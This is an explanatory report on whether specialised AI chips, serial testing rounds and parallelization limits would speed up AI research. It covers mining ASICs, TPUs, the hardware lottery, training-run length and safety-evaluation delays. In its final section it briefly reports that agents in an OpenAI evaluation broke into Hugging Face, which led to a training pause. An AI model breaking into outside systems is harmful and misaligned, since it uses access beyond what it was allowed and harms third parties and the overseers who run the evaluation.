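| GPU | from 2010 | 10 to 100 times the speed of a CPU |
| FPGA | from 2011 | up to twice the speed of a GPU, for much less power |
| First dedicated chips | 2013 | 4 times the work per joule of a 2011 FPGA |
| Recent dedicated chips | 2026 | 830 times the work per joule of the first ones |

It is uncertain whether FPGAs were faster than GPUs. CoinDesk (2020) cites a calculation that the FPGA was twice as fast as the best GPU, but bortlesboat's *Mining & Hardware* describes the two as comparable in speed, with the FPGA using less power. The FPGA period lasted barely 18 months.

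The last two rows come from device figures in MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware*. Those figures imply that energy efficiency has improved about 827-fold since 2013. The page gives 827,000-fold because it overstates the older device's energy use by a factor of a thousand. That device makes 336 million attempts a second on 2.5 watts, so it uses 7,440 joules per trillion attempts, not 7.44 million. Today's best machine uses about 9.

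Investment came quickly once Bitcoin mining became profitable. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early adopters organised and financed a new industry themselves, and ended up with machines orders of magnitude better for mining than anything Intel or Nvidia could offer. This supports the claim that investors will pay for specialised chips when the reward is obvious.

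However, the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much AI chips would gain. SHA-256 is one fixed calculation that needs almost no memory, and each attempt is independent, so chips can work without exchanging data. An AI chip has to load parameters, store intermediate results and exchange data with other chips. Averaged over six applications, the first TPU spent 43% of its time waiting for parameters to load, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would have made it at most 2.3 times as fast on that average.

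Mining chips also started far behind in manufacturing. According to Lopp, the first ones used processes of more than 100 nanometres and later ones used 16, so part of the 830-fold gain came from catching up with the rest of the chip industry. AI chips already use the most advanced processes, so they can't gain in this way. They may also lose much of their advantage if developers want to test a different kind of design, a problem mining chips don't face because their calculation never changes.

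### Specialised chips in 2025 and 2026

Several large companies now have their own AI chips, and startups have gone further by building chips for a single architecture or even a single model. The gains below are the companies' own figures.

| Company and chip | Use | Gain the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Ironwood | training and running models | 5 times the computing in use of TPU v5p |
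| Amazon, Trainium2 | training and running models | 30% to 40% more performance per dollar than its GPU servers of the time |
| Microsoft, Maia 200 | running models | 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had |
| Etched, Sohu | running transformers only | eight chips replace 160 H100s |
| Taalas, HC1 | running one small Llama model | nearly 10 times the speed of the fastest alternative |

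Meta designed its first MTIA chips mainly to rank posts and advertisements. OpenAI announced a chip with Broadcom in October 2025 and planned to start installing it in the second half of 2026.

Companies tend to claim larger gains for more specialised chips. Amazon and Microsoft, whose chips must handle many models, report gains of about a third over GPUs or other recent hardware. Etched claims a 20-fold gain per chip, but only for transformers. Taalas builds a model's parameters into the silicon, which removes most of the data movement but means the chip can only ever run that model.

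Google's figure has the best support. Google Cloud based it on measurements across its own fleet in January 2026, and it matches the fivefold rise in specified peak speed. But it compares one TPU with an older TPU, so it doesn't establish a lead over Nvidia. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, allows fairer comparisons between companies because everyone follows the same rules and rivals can examine the results, although the chipmakers run the tests themselves.

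Purchases are also evidence, since a buyer has usually tried the product. The Next Platform's *Ironwood* page lists a $10 billion deal in January 2026 for OpenAI to run models on chips from Cerebras, a maker of wafer-sized processors. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips at New Carlisle.

A specialised chip can save a developer money even if the developer never installs it. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before deploying any TPUs, because Nvidia had to compete with them. Outsiders can't check this estimate. If it is right, OpenAI immediately got about 1.4 times as much computing for its money, which is more than Amazon or Microsoft claim for their own chips. It would also mean that part of a custom chip's advantage comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, and Nvidia can remove that part by cutting prices.

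Most of the chips with the largest claimed gains cannot train models, but they can free other chips for research. If chips that only run models took over all the work for users, OpenAI could roughly double its R&D computing without giving up any customers, given how it split its computing in 2025. Some training methods also require a model to produce many answers, and these chips could do that part for the architectures they support. But they cannot bring small-scale tests of new architectures the kind of gains that dedicated chips brought to cryptocurrency mining.

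### How long a chip takes, and what it costs

Jouppi and colleagues say it takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy an AI chip. The split below is illustrative and assumes a 30-month project. In practice the steps overlap, and an error in the first chips can force engineers to repeat several of them.

| Step | What the engineers do | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | choose the arithmetic, memory and number formats, and simulate them | 5 |
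| Logic design and verification | describe the circuits in code and search for errors | 9 |
| Physical design | place the blocks on the chip and route the wires | 4 |
| First chips | wait while a factory makes masks and trial wafers | 4 |
| Testing | check the chips and correct faults | 3 |
| Production | make the chip in volume, install it and adapt the software | 5 |

An FPGA avoids most of this. Communications of the ACM's *Making Chips Smarter* reported in 2017 that Microsoft could load a new design onto its FPGAs in minutes, which had previously taken two years or more. The disadvantage is speed. Google began the TPU project with FPGAs but dropped them because they could not compete with the GPUs of the day.

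Design cost varies even more than design time. International Business Strategies, a consultancy, estimates that designing a 5-nanometre chip costs about $540 million, including software. Taalas reports spending about $30 million on its first product, which uses an older process and repeats a simple structure. Venture investors have funded attempts at the lower end of this range. In the 18 months after Google revealed the TPU in 2016, they put $1.5 billion into 45 startups, an average of about $33 million each. Even at Google, the TPU team had few engineers and a tight budget, according to The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*.

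### What AI has shortened so far

The best-known attempt to speed up this process with AI is Google's AlphaChip, which places the large blocks of a chip. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers, who could take months. Google used AlphaChip's layouts in later TPUs.

A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, disputed the result after trying to reproduce the method in 2023. It found that simulated annealing, a decades-old technique of making random changes and mostly keeping the ones that help, usually did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used much less computing power, and had stopped training too soon. These objections are serious, but Google has not released the internal chip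 designs that outsiders would need to repeat the original test, so the size of the method's advantage over good conventional software remains unclear.

The dispute has a limited effect on the arrival date because block placement is only part of physical design. Even if AI eliminated all four months of physical design in the illustration, the project would still take 26 months. Conventional tools can take a week for each layout attempt, so faster layout lets engineers try more alternatives, but they may use the saved time to improve the chip instead of finishing it sooner. Verification takes longer and is harder to automate, because an undetected error can ruin an entire production run. If AI halved the time for architecture, logic design, verification and physical design, the project would take 21 months. AlphaChip is not evidence for a saving of that size, and a human-level system might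 well achieve more.

### The gain that remains on arrival

Suppose a company starts work on a chip that would do ten times as much work per dollar as today's best general chip. It arrives in 2.5 years, and general chips improve 1.4 times a year in the meantime. The advantage on arrival is

advantage on arrival = advantage over today's chips ÷ (yearly improvement)^(years of waiting)

General chips will have improved by a factor of 1.4^2.5, or 2.3, so the new chip will be only about 4.3 times as good as what the developer could buy instead. With the 30% yearly improvement in price-performance used earlier, it would be about 5.2 times as good.

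| Advantage over today's chips | Arrives in 15 months | Arrives in 21 months | Arrives in 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 30 times | 19.7 | 16.6 | 12.9 |

If a chip twice as good as today's takes 30 months to arrive, it is already out of date by then. Any lead a chip has when it arrives also keeps shrinking, so without a successor, the tenfold chip loses its advantage about 4.3 years after it arrives.

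A developer can use the same numbers to decide whether to wait. A fixed sum spent on today's chips starts producing results at once, while the same sum spent on the tenfold chip produces nothing for 2.5 years, then produces results ten times as fast and catches up about 2.8 years after the start. If a thousand tests would take less than 2.8 years on today's chips, they will finish sooner without waiting, so specialised hardware that nobody has yet begun to design can't shorten the interval.

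Existing chips reduce the gain further. Suppose the world's stock of computing would triple in a year with general chips alone, making two thirds of it new. If buyers instead spend half that year's money on the new chip, which provides 4.3 times the computing per dollar, the total is 2.1 times what general chips alone would have provided. Even this gain assumes that factories, memory makers and power companies can support the new chip as easily as the old ones.

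### How many chips justify the design cost

A developer pays for a design once, however many chips it buys. If D is the design cost and A is the chip's advantage per dollar on arrival, the new chip pays for itself once the developer needs more computing than it could buy in general chips for

break-even spending = D × A ÷ (A − 1)

With a design cost of $500 million, and New Carlisle's $50,000 per H100-equivalent, which includes the data centre, the break-even points are as follows.

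| Advantage per dollar on arrival | Break-even spending on general chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | $5.5 billion | 110,000 |
| 1.3 times | $2.2 billion | 43,000 |
| 2 times | $1 billion | 20,000 |
| 4.3 times | $650 million | 13,000 |

Even a chip with a 10% advantage would repay its design cost if it replaced about 6% of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This helps explain why so many large companies design their own chips despite modest gains. Design cost is a much greater obstacle for a chip tailored to one untested AI design. A test at 1% of frontier size costs about $7 million in computing, so even a perfect chip for that test could save no more than that.

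## Judging which designs specialised chips leave out

A company can only build a specialised chip for designs that somebody has already found, so these chips make familiar architectures cheaper to test and do little or nothing for the rest. A developer that buys them may run many more tests but try fewer kinds of design. A forecaster who reports only the total number of tests would miss the drop in variety.

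### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) coined the phrase "the hardware lottery", in a paper of that name, for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the ingredients of today's deep networks, including the method for training them, but the field took decades to accept them. CPUs fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, which made it impractical to train networks with many layers. In the 2000s researchers began to train them on GPUs built for video games. Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 for a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

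Few of the designs tested by 1995 were deep networks, largely because each test cost so much. Hooker expects specialised AI chips to have a similar effect on whatever comes after today's networks, though she admits the evidence is limited because nobody can rerun history with different chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it word by word, could lose out to transformers in this way. That example is debatable, because working on a whole passage at once involves a lot of the arithmetic that chips do best.

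### Why chips favour large, dense matrices

The engineer Jacob Cannell explains the technical cause in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, an essay from about 2022. A GPU of that time could do about 10^15 low-precision operations a second but read only about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so it had to do about a thousand operations per byte to run at full speed.

Suppose one layer of a network has n × n parameters of one byte each, and the chip applies them to B inputs at once. It reads n² bytes and does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each input. Ignoring the inputs themselves, which are much smaller than the parameters if n is large,

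operations per byte = 2n²B ÷ n² = 2B

With a single input, the chip does two operations per byte and uses 0.2% of its arithmetic speed. With 500 inputs it can run at full speed.

Transformers easily supply that many inputs during training, because they process all the words of a long passage together. A recurrent network must finish processing each word before it starts the next, so each passage supplies only one input at a time. Developers can train it on 500 passages at once, but then the chip must hold 500 separate sets of working memory. Cannell considers this a key reason why recurrent networks stalled.

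In a sparse network, most of the parameters are zero. If 90% are zero, the network needs only a tenth of the multiplications. But the nonzero parameters are scattered, and a GPU works best on full blocks of numbers. If the GPU multiplies by the zeros anyway, it does as many multiplications as it would for a full network.

### Capsule networks

Capsule networks are a well-documented case of a design that ran badly on existing chips. They recognise images using groups of neurons that represent an object's parts and their positions, and that vote on what the whole object is. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, argued that engineers were doing excellent work on five-year-old benchmarks while gradually making new ideas harder to explore. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Capsules*, report that Barham and Isard's capsule model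 needed about a quarter of the operations and a sixteenth of the parameters of a standard image network, but still ran significantly slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

Part of the cause was software. A calculation runs fast on a GPU only if it has a good kernel, a small program tuned to that chip. Barham and Isard got mixed results from tools that write kernels automatically. One tool beat a hand-written capsule kernel after about 17 minutes, but its kernel for a standard image operation was still eight times too slow after an hour. In ordinary AI software, the best approach they found was to build capsules from existing kernels, which moved about a hundred times more data than necessary. AI systems that write good kernels could remove much of this handicap, but they can't make a chip read its memory faster.

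Other measurements give a rough idea of how much GPUs slow capsule networks. Routing took about 75% of the time needed to run a trained capsule network on a GPU, according to *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019), so eliminating that time would make the network only about four times as fast. *Shifting Capsule Networks from the Cloud to the Deep Edge* (2021) describes hardware that did the routing inside the memory and made the network 2.44 times as fast. If GPUs slow training by a similar factor, a laboratory could test less than half as many capsule designs on them as on suitable hardware, which would be a serious handicap but would not come close to excluding those designs.

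The handicap also affects how researchers compare designs. The capsule network benefits from needing fewer operations if each design gets the same number of FLOP, but it loses that advantage if each gets the same chip time. Developers pay for chip time, so a forecaster should use it to estimate how many unusual designs developers can afford to test.

Not much may have been lost in the case of capsule networks. Many researchers believed that they were more robust than standard image networks, but Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) compared the two in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* and concluded that they were not. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that the number of capsule papers per year had levelled off, possibly because the field is hard to enter. It is difficult to tell how far researchers gave up because the idea was weak or because it needed too much computation.

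### Fast and slow lanes

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, expected specialisation to divide computing into a fast lane, where users get powerful custom chips, and a slow lane, where they stay on general chips. General chips improve more slowly as customers leave, because there is less money to fund their development. A use ends up in the slow lane if a specialised chip would barely speed it up, if too few people need one, or if the people who need one can't coordinate their orders.

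New AI designs often lack enough demand to justify a specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth estimated that when general chips improve by 8% a year, a specialised chip that is ten times as fast pays off only if its maker produces about 27,000 of them, or about 81,000 if it is twice as fast. A small-scale test of a new architecture might use a few dozen chips for a few days.

Thompson and Spanuth mainly had CPUs in mind when they described general-purpose chips as the slow lane. In AI research the general-purpose chip is now the GPU, which still attracts heavy investment. An unusual design therefore still benefits from that investment if it runs tolerably on GPUs, but not if it needs very different hardware.

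### Adapting designs, chips and fleets

Researchers can also adapt their ideas to the chips they have, and Thompson and Spanuth expected them to rewrite their algorithms to use a fast chip once one existed. Sparse and recurrent ideas have survived, but mainly in forms that suit a GPU. A mixture of experts, for example, is sparse only in large blocks, so each block it uses is still a dense matrix. DeltaNet and Mamba2 have a fixed-size memory like a recurrent network's, but they do most of their training arithmetic as matrix multiplication.

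Programmable chips leave out fewer designs. Developers can write their own kernels for a GPU, and FPGAs are more flexible still, though Hooker notes that even simple algorithms are painful to write for them. She also expected chip makers to add support for sparse networks, and some had already started. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, so that chip makers can see a market. This probably works best for ideas close to the mainstream. Hooker reports a rule that hardware is worth its cost only if its use lasts more than three years, which gives makers a reason to wait until an idea has been shown to work.

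Chips that only run finished models need not limit which designs researchers can test, since they free general chips for tests of any kind. But if these chips can run only transformers and a different design proves better, the developer has to serve the new model on general chips, which takes them away from research, or wait years for specialised chips that can run it. The developer may decide that a somewhat better design isn't worth the trouble.

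### How many designs one generation of chips allows

Cannell also argues that each generation of hardware has a fixed potential, and that a few thousand researchers need only a few years to learn how to use it. After that, he says, returns diminish, and the best teams can get years ahead of the others but never decades. If he is right, this limits the number of useful designs.

Suppose 3,000 researchers would need five years to test thousands of designs, or 15,000 researcher-years of work. AI systems that did the work of 150,000 researchers could finish in about five weeks if they had enough computing for the tests. A new chip takes two to three years to develop, so for most of that time developers would gain little from testing more designs.

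Later non-transformer models support only part of this claim. Researchers were training neural networks on GPUs in the mid-2000s, but the transformer didn't appear until 2017, and the automated searches of 2025 and 2026 were still finding improvements in linear attention. Those gaps are much longer than a few years. Cannell could reply that GPUs changed enough in that time to count as several generations. But unless somebody defines a generation in advance, almost any date would fit the claim.

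The evidence for diminishing returns is better. Many of ASI-ARCH's designs beat DeltaNet in the first test, but at the largest size even the best finalist beat it by less than a point. The evidence comes from one family of designs and one search program, so either of those, rather than the chips, may have limited the gains.

Cannell also thought it unlikely that transformers in their current form would reach human level, because they give up recurrence. He expected that letting a model write notes and read them back would help, but only within tight limits. Reasoning models such as o1 do something similar, and they have become the standard. So far, developers have got further than he expected with a design that suits the chips.

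### Ten thousand tests of one family

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 tests a year on general chips, half of them on transformers and half on other designs. For the same money, it could buy chips that test transformers ten times as fast but can't run anything else. It would then run 10,000 tests a year, all on transformers.

The comparison of the two fleets assumes that the results in each group follow the same bell curve and that the tests are independent. The last two columns give the expected score of the best design found, in standard deviations above the average.

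| Spending | Transformer tests | Other tests | Best transformer | Best other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on general chips | 500 | 500 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Half on each kind | 5,000 | 500 | 3.68 | 3.04 |
| All on specialised chips | 10,000 | 0 | 3.85 | none |

The specialised fleet does better here, but running 10,000 transformer tests instead of 500 improves the best result by only 0.81 standard deviations. If the other designs were better by that much on average, 500 tests of them would find one as good as the best of 10,000 transformers. The same would happen if their average were equal but their results varied 27% more. Most departures from a successful design probably fail, so the other designs' average may well be lower. Even with an average one standard deviation lower, 500 tests would be enough if their results varied 1.6 times as much as the transformers'.

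The larger number of tested designs is therefore a gain when transformers still have plenty of room to improve and the alternatives are unlikely to produce anything exceptional. Hooker similarly argues that betting heavily on specialised chips makes sense for someone who thinks future breakthroughs will come from giving neural networks more data and computing. Learning from one test to the next is another reason to concentrate on one family, because improvements within a family can build on each other. The larger number is a loss if the family is close to its limit or the best remaining ideas lie outside it.

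A mixed fleet is a precaution that sacrifices little performance. In the example, a developer that spends half its money on each kind of chip can still run all 500 tests of other designs, and gives up only 0.17 standard deviations on its best transformer. Forecasters should therefore ask how much of a fleet can run unfamiliar designs, rather than assume that specialised chips will replace every general one.

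### Specialising too early

If a chip takes two and a half years to arrive and has to stay useful for three more, its buyer is betting that today's leading architecture will still lead in five or six years. The transformer has kept its lead so far, unlike earlier favourites. In the 1980s, companies and governments paid for machines suited to Lisp and Prolog, the programming languages of the logic-based AI that dominated research. Hooker lists the Connection Machine and Japan's fifth-generation computer project among these machines, and says they were poorly suited to neural networks. The Connection Machine's maker later went bankrupt.

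Thompson and Spanuth point out that a specialised chip quickly becomes obsolete if the underlying calculations keep changing. A developer can watch for this by keeping some general-purpose chips and using them to test every kind of design at small scale. If a growing share of the best designs in those tests can't run on its specialised chips, the developer has specialised too early.

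## Estimating how long one round of testing takes

Even a fleet that can run every kind of design can't give a developer the result of a test before the test has finished. More hardware multiplies the tests that run side by side, but it does nothing for a design that nobody can propose until an earlier result is in. That design has to wait for the next round, so

interval = number of rounds × time per round

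Suppose a developer wants to test 1,000 designs.

| How the developer divides the tests | Time per round | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 1,000 | three months | three months |
| 20 rounds of 50 | three months | five years |
| 20 rounds of 50 | one week | 20 weeks |

The plans in the first two rows have the same number of tests, each of the same length, but the second plan takes 20 times as long. The one-round plan needs 20 times as much hardware because it runs 1,000 tests at once rather than 50. With that much hardware, a developer running 20 rounds could test 20,000 designs, but would still need five years.

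A developer can start a new test whenever some chips come free, without waiting for a whole batch to finish. This cuts idle time but doesn't shorten the longest chain of tests that must run in sequence. A design that draws on 19 successive results still has to wait for those 19 tests to run one after another.

### What later rounds add

Testing every design in one round is fastest, but later designs can't then build on earlier results. If results again follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 designs in a single round scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 50 scores about 2.2. The same 1,000 tests could be split into 20 rounds of 50, with each round starting from the previous winner. Improvements get harder to find, so it would be far too optimistic to expect every round to gain as much as the first, for a total of 45 standard deviations. But even if each round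 gained only 80% as much as the one before, the total would be about 11, more than three times the gain from a single round.

The economist Richard Nelson, working on a similar problem for the US Air Force, recommended running competing projects in parallel during the early, cheaper stages of development, especially when seeking a large technical advance (*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, 1959). His advice supports the staged testing of AI designs described earlier.

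The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of how much progress has to come in sequence. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, or about one every nine days. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Together, the records made training 31 times as fast. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6.

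In the first week, contestants with enough machines could have tried any imported idea that existed in May 2024. These ideas account for at most 55% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The inventions are more likely to have needed earlier results, and they became more common as the contest went on. One of the first 20 records relied on them, compared with a third of the records since January 2025. If the search for AI designs follows the same course, a first wave of tests can run largely in parallel, and later progress will depend more on the number of rounds.

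### The parts of a round

Training is only one part of a round. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity. For a single round, that delay includes the time to propose a design, write its code, train it, measure the result and decide what to try next.

| Part | Small-scale test, days | Full-scale test, days |
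|---|---|---|
| Proposing | 1 (assumed) | 14 (assumed) |
| Coding | 3 | 14 (assumed) |
| Training | 0.5 | 90 |
| Measuring | almost none | 7 |
| Deciding | 1 (assumed) | 7 (assumed) |
| Total | 5.5 | 132 |

The coding figure for small tests is based on Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which describes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The half-day of training matches the original Transformer, which took 12 hours on eight GPUs. Some small tests are far shorter. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks using 14,000 chip-hours. That is about 1.4 chip-hours per run, or ten minutes on eight chips. The best agent cut training steps by only 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930, and many of the runs presumably changed settings rather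 than designs.

Measuring a small model's loss takes almost no extra time, because the training run already produces it. A frontier model needs longer tests. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark of AI research in which each attempt can last up to eight hours, so a week of testing allows for repeats and for other skills. They also say that current frontier training runs can last three months or more. The time for proposing designs and making decisions is the least certain. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, agents help its researchers run more experiments, but people still set priorities and judge the results.

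Chips that train ten times as fast would shorten the full-scale round from 132 days to 51, but the small-scale round only from 5.5 days to about 5. Writing code ten times as fast would help the small-scale round more, cutting it roughly in half and the full-scale round by a tenth. A forecaster therefore can't apply the same speed-up to both rounds.

A developer following Nelson's advice could run 19 small-scale rounds of a week each and then one full-scale round in about 38 weeks. Running all 20 rounds at full scale would take over seven years.

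### Why frontier runs may stop getting longer

Frontier training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI examined 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs reached nine months, a developer could complete only four full-scale rounds every three years, even without counting the other parts of each round.

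There is an economic reason for runs to stop lengthening before they get much beyond that. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting early leaves more time to train, while starting late allows the developer to buy better chips. If the computing that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, and the run starts at time S and ends at time T, then

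computing by the deadline ∝ e^(gS) × (T − S)

This is largest when T − S = 1/g. A run longer than this loses to a rival that starts later with better hardware. Improvements in algorithms strengthen the effect, because a developer usually chooses its recipe at the start of a run and can't easily adopt them mid-run.

| What improves while the developer waits | Best length of a run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
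| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, if the developer can add chips during the run | 10.2 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, if it can't | 6.5 months |

Epoch AI has since updated the case with chips and algorithms. It assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The corresponding continuous rates, 1.10 and 0.30, add up to 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

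The same formula suggests that runs would get shorter if human-level AI sped up research. The best length for a run would be 4.6 months if algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, and 2.4 months if they became a hundred times as efficient. Developers would have too much to gain by waiting for better algorithms to commit a cluster to one recipe for most of a year. They would then need more chips to do the same amount of computing in less time.

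Actual runs are shorter than the calculated limit. In a comment under the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an Epoch researcher notes that recent large runs often take up to 90 days, and treats the economic argument as an upper bound, not the only thing developers consider. Breakdowns are another reason to keep runs short. Sevilla and colleagues mention that hardware failures kept Meta from training its OPT model for more than a day or two without interruption. They also exclude developers that rent chips. A renter could wait until just before the deadline and then train very briefly on an enormous number of chips, if one run could use that many.

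### Why one run can't use ever more chips

Training consists of many steps, and each starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. A developer can split the arithmetic within a step across thousands of chips, but must run the steps in order. The chips must also exchange data at the end of each step to combine their results.

According to an Epoch AI text that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs for about two months. That is 2,000 times as many chips as the original Transformer used, running for 120 times as long. The more GPUs a run uses, the more data they must move each second, both within each chip and between chips. Past some point, the GPUs spend more time exchanging data than calculating.

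Suppose a run on 10,000 chips takes 90 days, 80 for arithmetic and 10 for moving data. With ten times as many chips, the arithmetic takes eight days. If moving the data still takes ten, the run takes 18 days, making it five times as fast. Another tenfold increase in chips shortens the run to 10.8 days, only 1.7 times as fast as before. These estimates are optimistic, because moving the data usually takes longer with more chips. Developers can also reduce the number of steps by processing more examples in each one, but beyond a certain number, extra examples hardly improve the adjustment made in each step.

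Faster chips have the same problem if only their arithmetic improves. A chip that calculates ten times as fast but moves data at the old speed would also cut the run to 18 days. If both improved tenfold, the run would take nine days. Training separate designs in parallel avoids this problem, since ten clusters can train ten designs in the time one cluster takes to train one.

### A ceiling on parallel research

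The limit on splitting up work applies to whole research programmes too. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He disputes how economists' growth models treat automated research, which is to assume that doubling the research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however much effort there already is. He argues that if two teams do the same research, the second copy is almost worthless. He adds that no number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

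He therefore puts a ceiling on the useful effort:

effective research = the smaller of (research effort available) and (research effort that can work in parallel)

The second quantity depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which is anything that helps people or machines divide work and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Research can raise this ceiling, so he isn't proposing a fixed physical limit.

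Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated laboratory starts with 1,000 AI researchers and can coordinate up to 10,000. The number of researchers doubles every month, and the number it can coordinate doubles every four months. After about four and a half months, the laboratory has more researchers than it can coordinate. After a year it has 4.1 million but can coordinate only 80,000 of them.

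Trammell's main result is that once AI does all the research and better AI means more researchers, the course of progress depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, progress still accelerates without limit, only later. If it rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress faster but won't make it keep accelerating. We can't distinguish these cases using past data on how algorithms improved as research effort grew, because those data don't show how quickly the ceiling rises.

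For AI, the ceiling has two causes. The first is what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. Some computations must wait for others, so extra chips let more experiments run at once without shortening any of them. The second is coordination. Copies of one model can share code and results immediately, so replacing people with AI systems might bring a large one-time gain. But today's copies also share the same biases, so a thousand of them might propose many versions of the same idea, and repeated designs don't add to the count.

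Trammell points out that how much this matters is unknown, and he still expects automation to produce a technological explosion. A passage from his paper, quoted in the forum post *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes two ways to find out. Researchers could give increasingly large groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed time and see when extra agents stop helping. They could also check whether past NanoGPT improvements work independently or only in combination. If they work independently, people could have found them all at once. The post's writer expects AI systems to eventually share their internal states directly, which would mostly solve the coordination problem and leave serial depth as the main constraint.

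In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that if this time never falls below some minimum, AI capability can't reach infinity on a finite date, although it does in many models. This holds however much each round achieves, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date. Progress can still be extremely fast.

The minimum matters much sooner for a count of designs. If the first round takes 13 weeks and each later one takes half as long as the one before, 20 rounds take just under 26 weeks. If no round can take less than a week, the 20 rounds take about 40 weeks. Ord thinks such minimums are likely and vary by type of improvement. He suggests decades for replacing today's chip-making technology, months for a better way of training a model from scratch, and seconds for redesigning a scaffold, the software around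 a model that gives it tools and instructions.

### Testing for safety

These times cover only measuring capability. If a developer must also show that a design is safe before continuing, the added time depends on how often it does that check. Suppose the check takes two weeks. Doing it once, before a final full-scale run, adds two weeks to the interval. If the developer does it between one-week rounds, 20 rounds take about 60 weeks instead of 20.

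How long outside evaluation takes varies too much between models to give a single number. GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended, which is a rough upper limit for that model, but OpenAI also used the time for other work on the product.

Evaluators also run out of suitable tests. METR reports a time horizon for each model, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord notes that METR's longest tasks take a person only 16 hours, and that METR doesn't consider the current set usable for estimating longer horizons. A model that succeeds at nearly all the tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or several weeks.

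Longer tasks take time to prepare because someone has to measure how long people need to complete them. An evaluator can hire many people to try different month-long tasks at once, but each attempt still takes a month. If horizons keep doubling about every three months, the pace Chan and colleagues give for the period since 2024, a set of tasks ten times as long would stay useful for only about ten months more. Ord points out that even a perfect score would show complete reliability on only one kind of computer work, and the model might still lack skills such as learning continually on the job.

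In the summer of 2026, safety work delayed OpenAI's training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that after agents in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for longer. The largest planned run had to wait while OpenAI trained and evaluated models at smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that this run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

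Two weeks is about a tenth of the 132-day round, but as long as two rounds of small tests. OpenAI resumed small-scale work first, so the longest delays mostly affected its largest runs, although it kept some small experiments on hold too. It reviewed each type of work separately before resuming it, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow development of its Astra model until it had suitable safeguards. Axios added that Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training powerful models under certain conditions, so such delays could affect more than one company.

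Longer delays are possible if safety research has to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that must keep the monthly risk of losing control of its AI below a fixed limit. In the main scenario, meeting that limit takes at least 17 months of safety research, even if the developer devotes all its computing to the work. Developing the AI at full speed takes 18 months. These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

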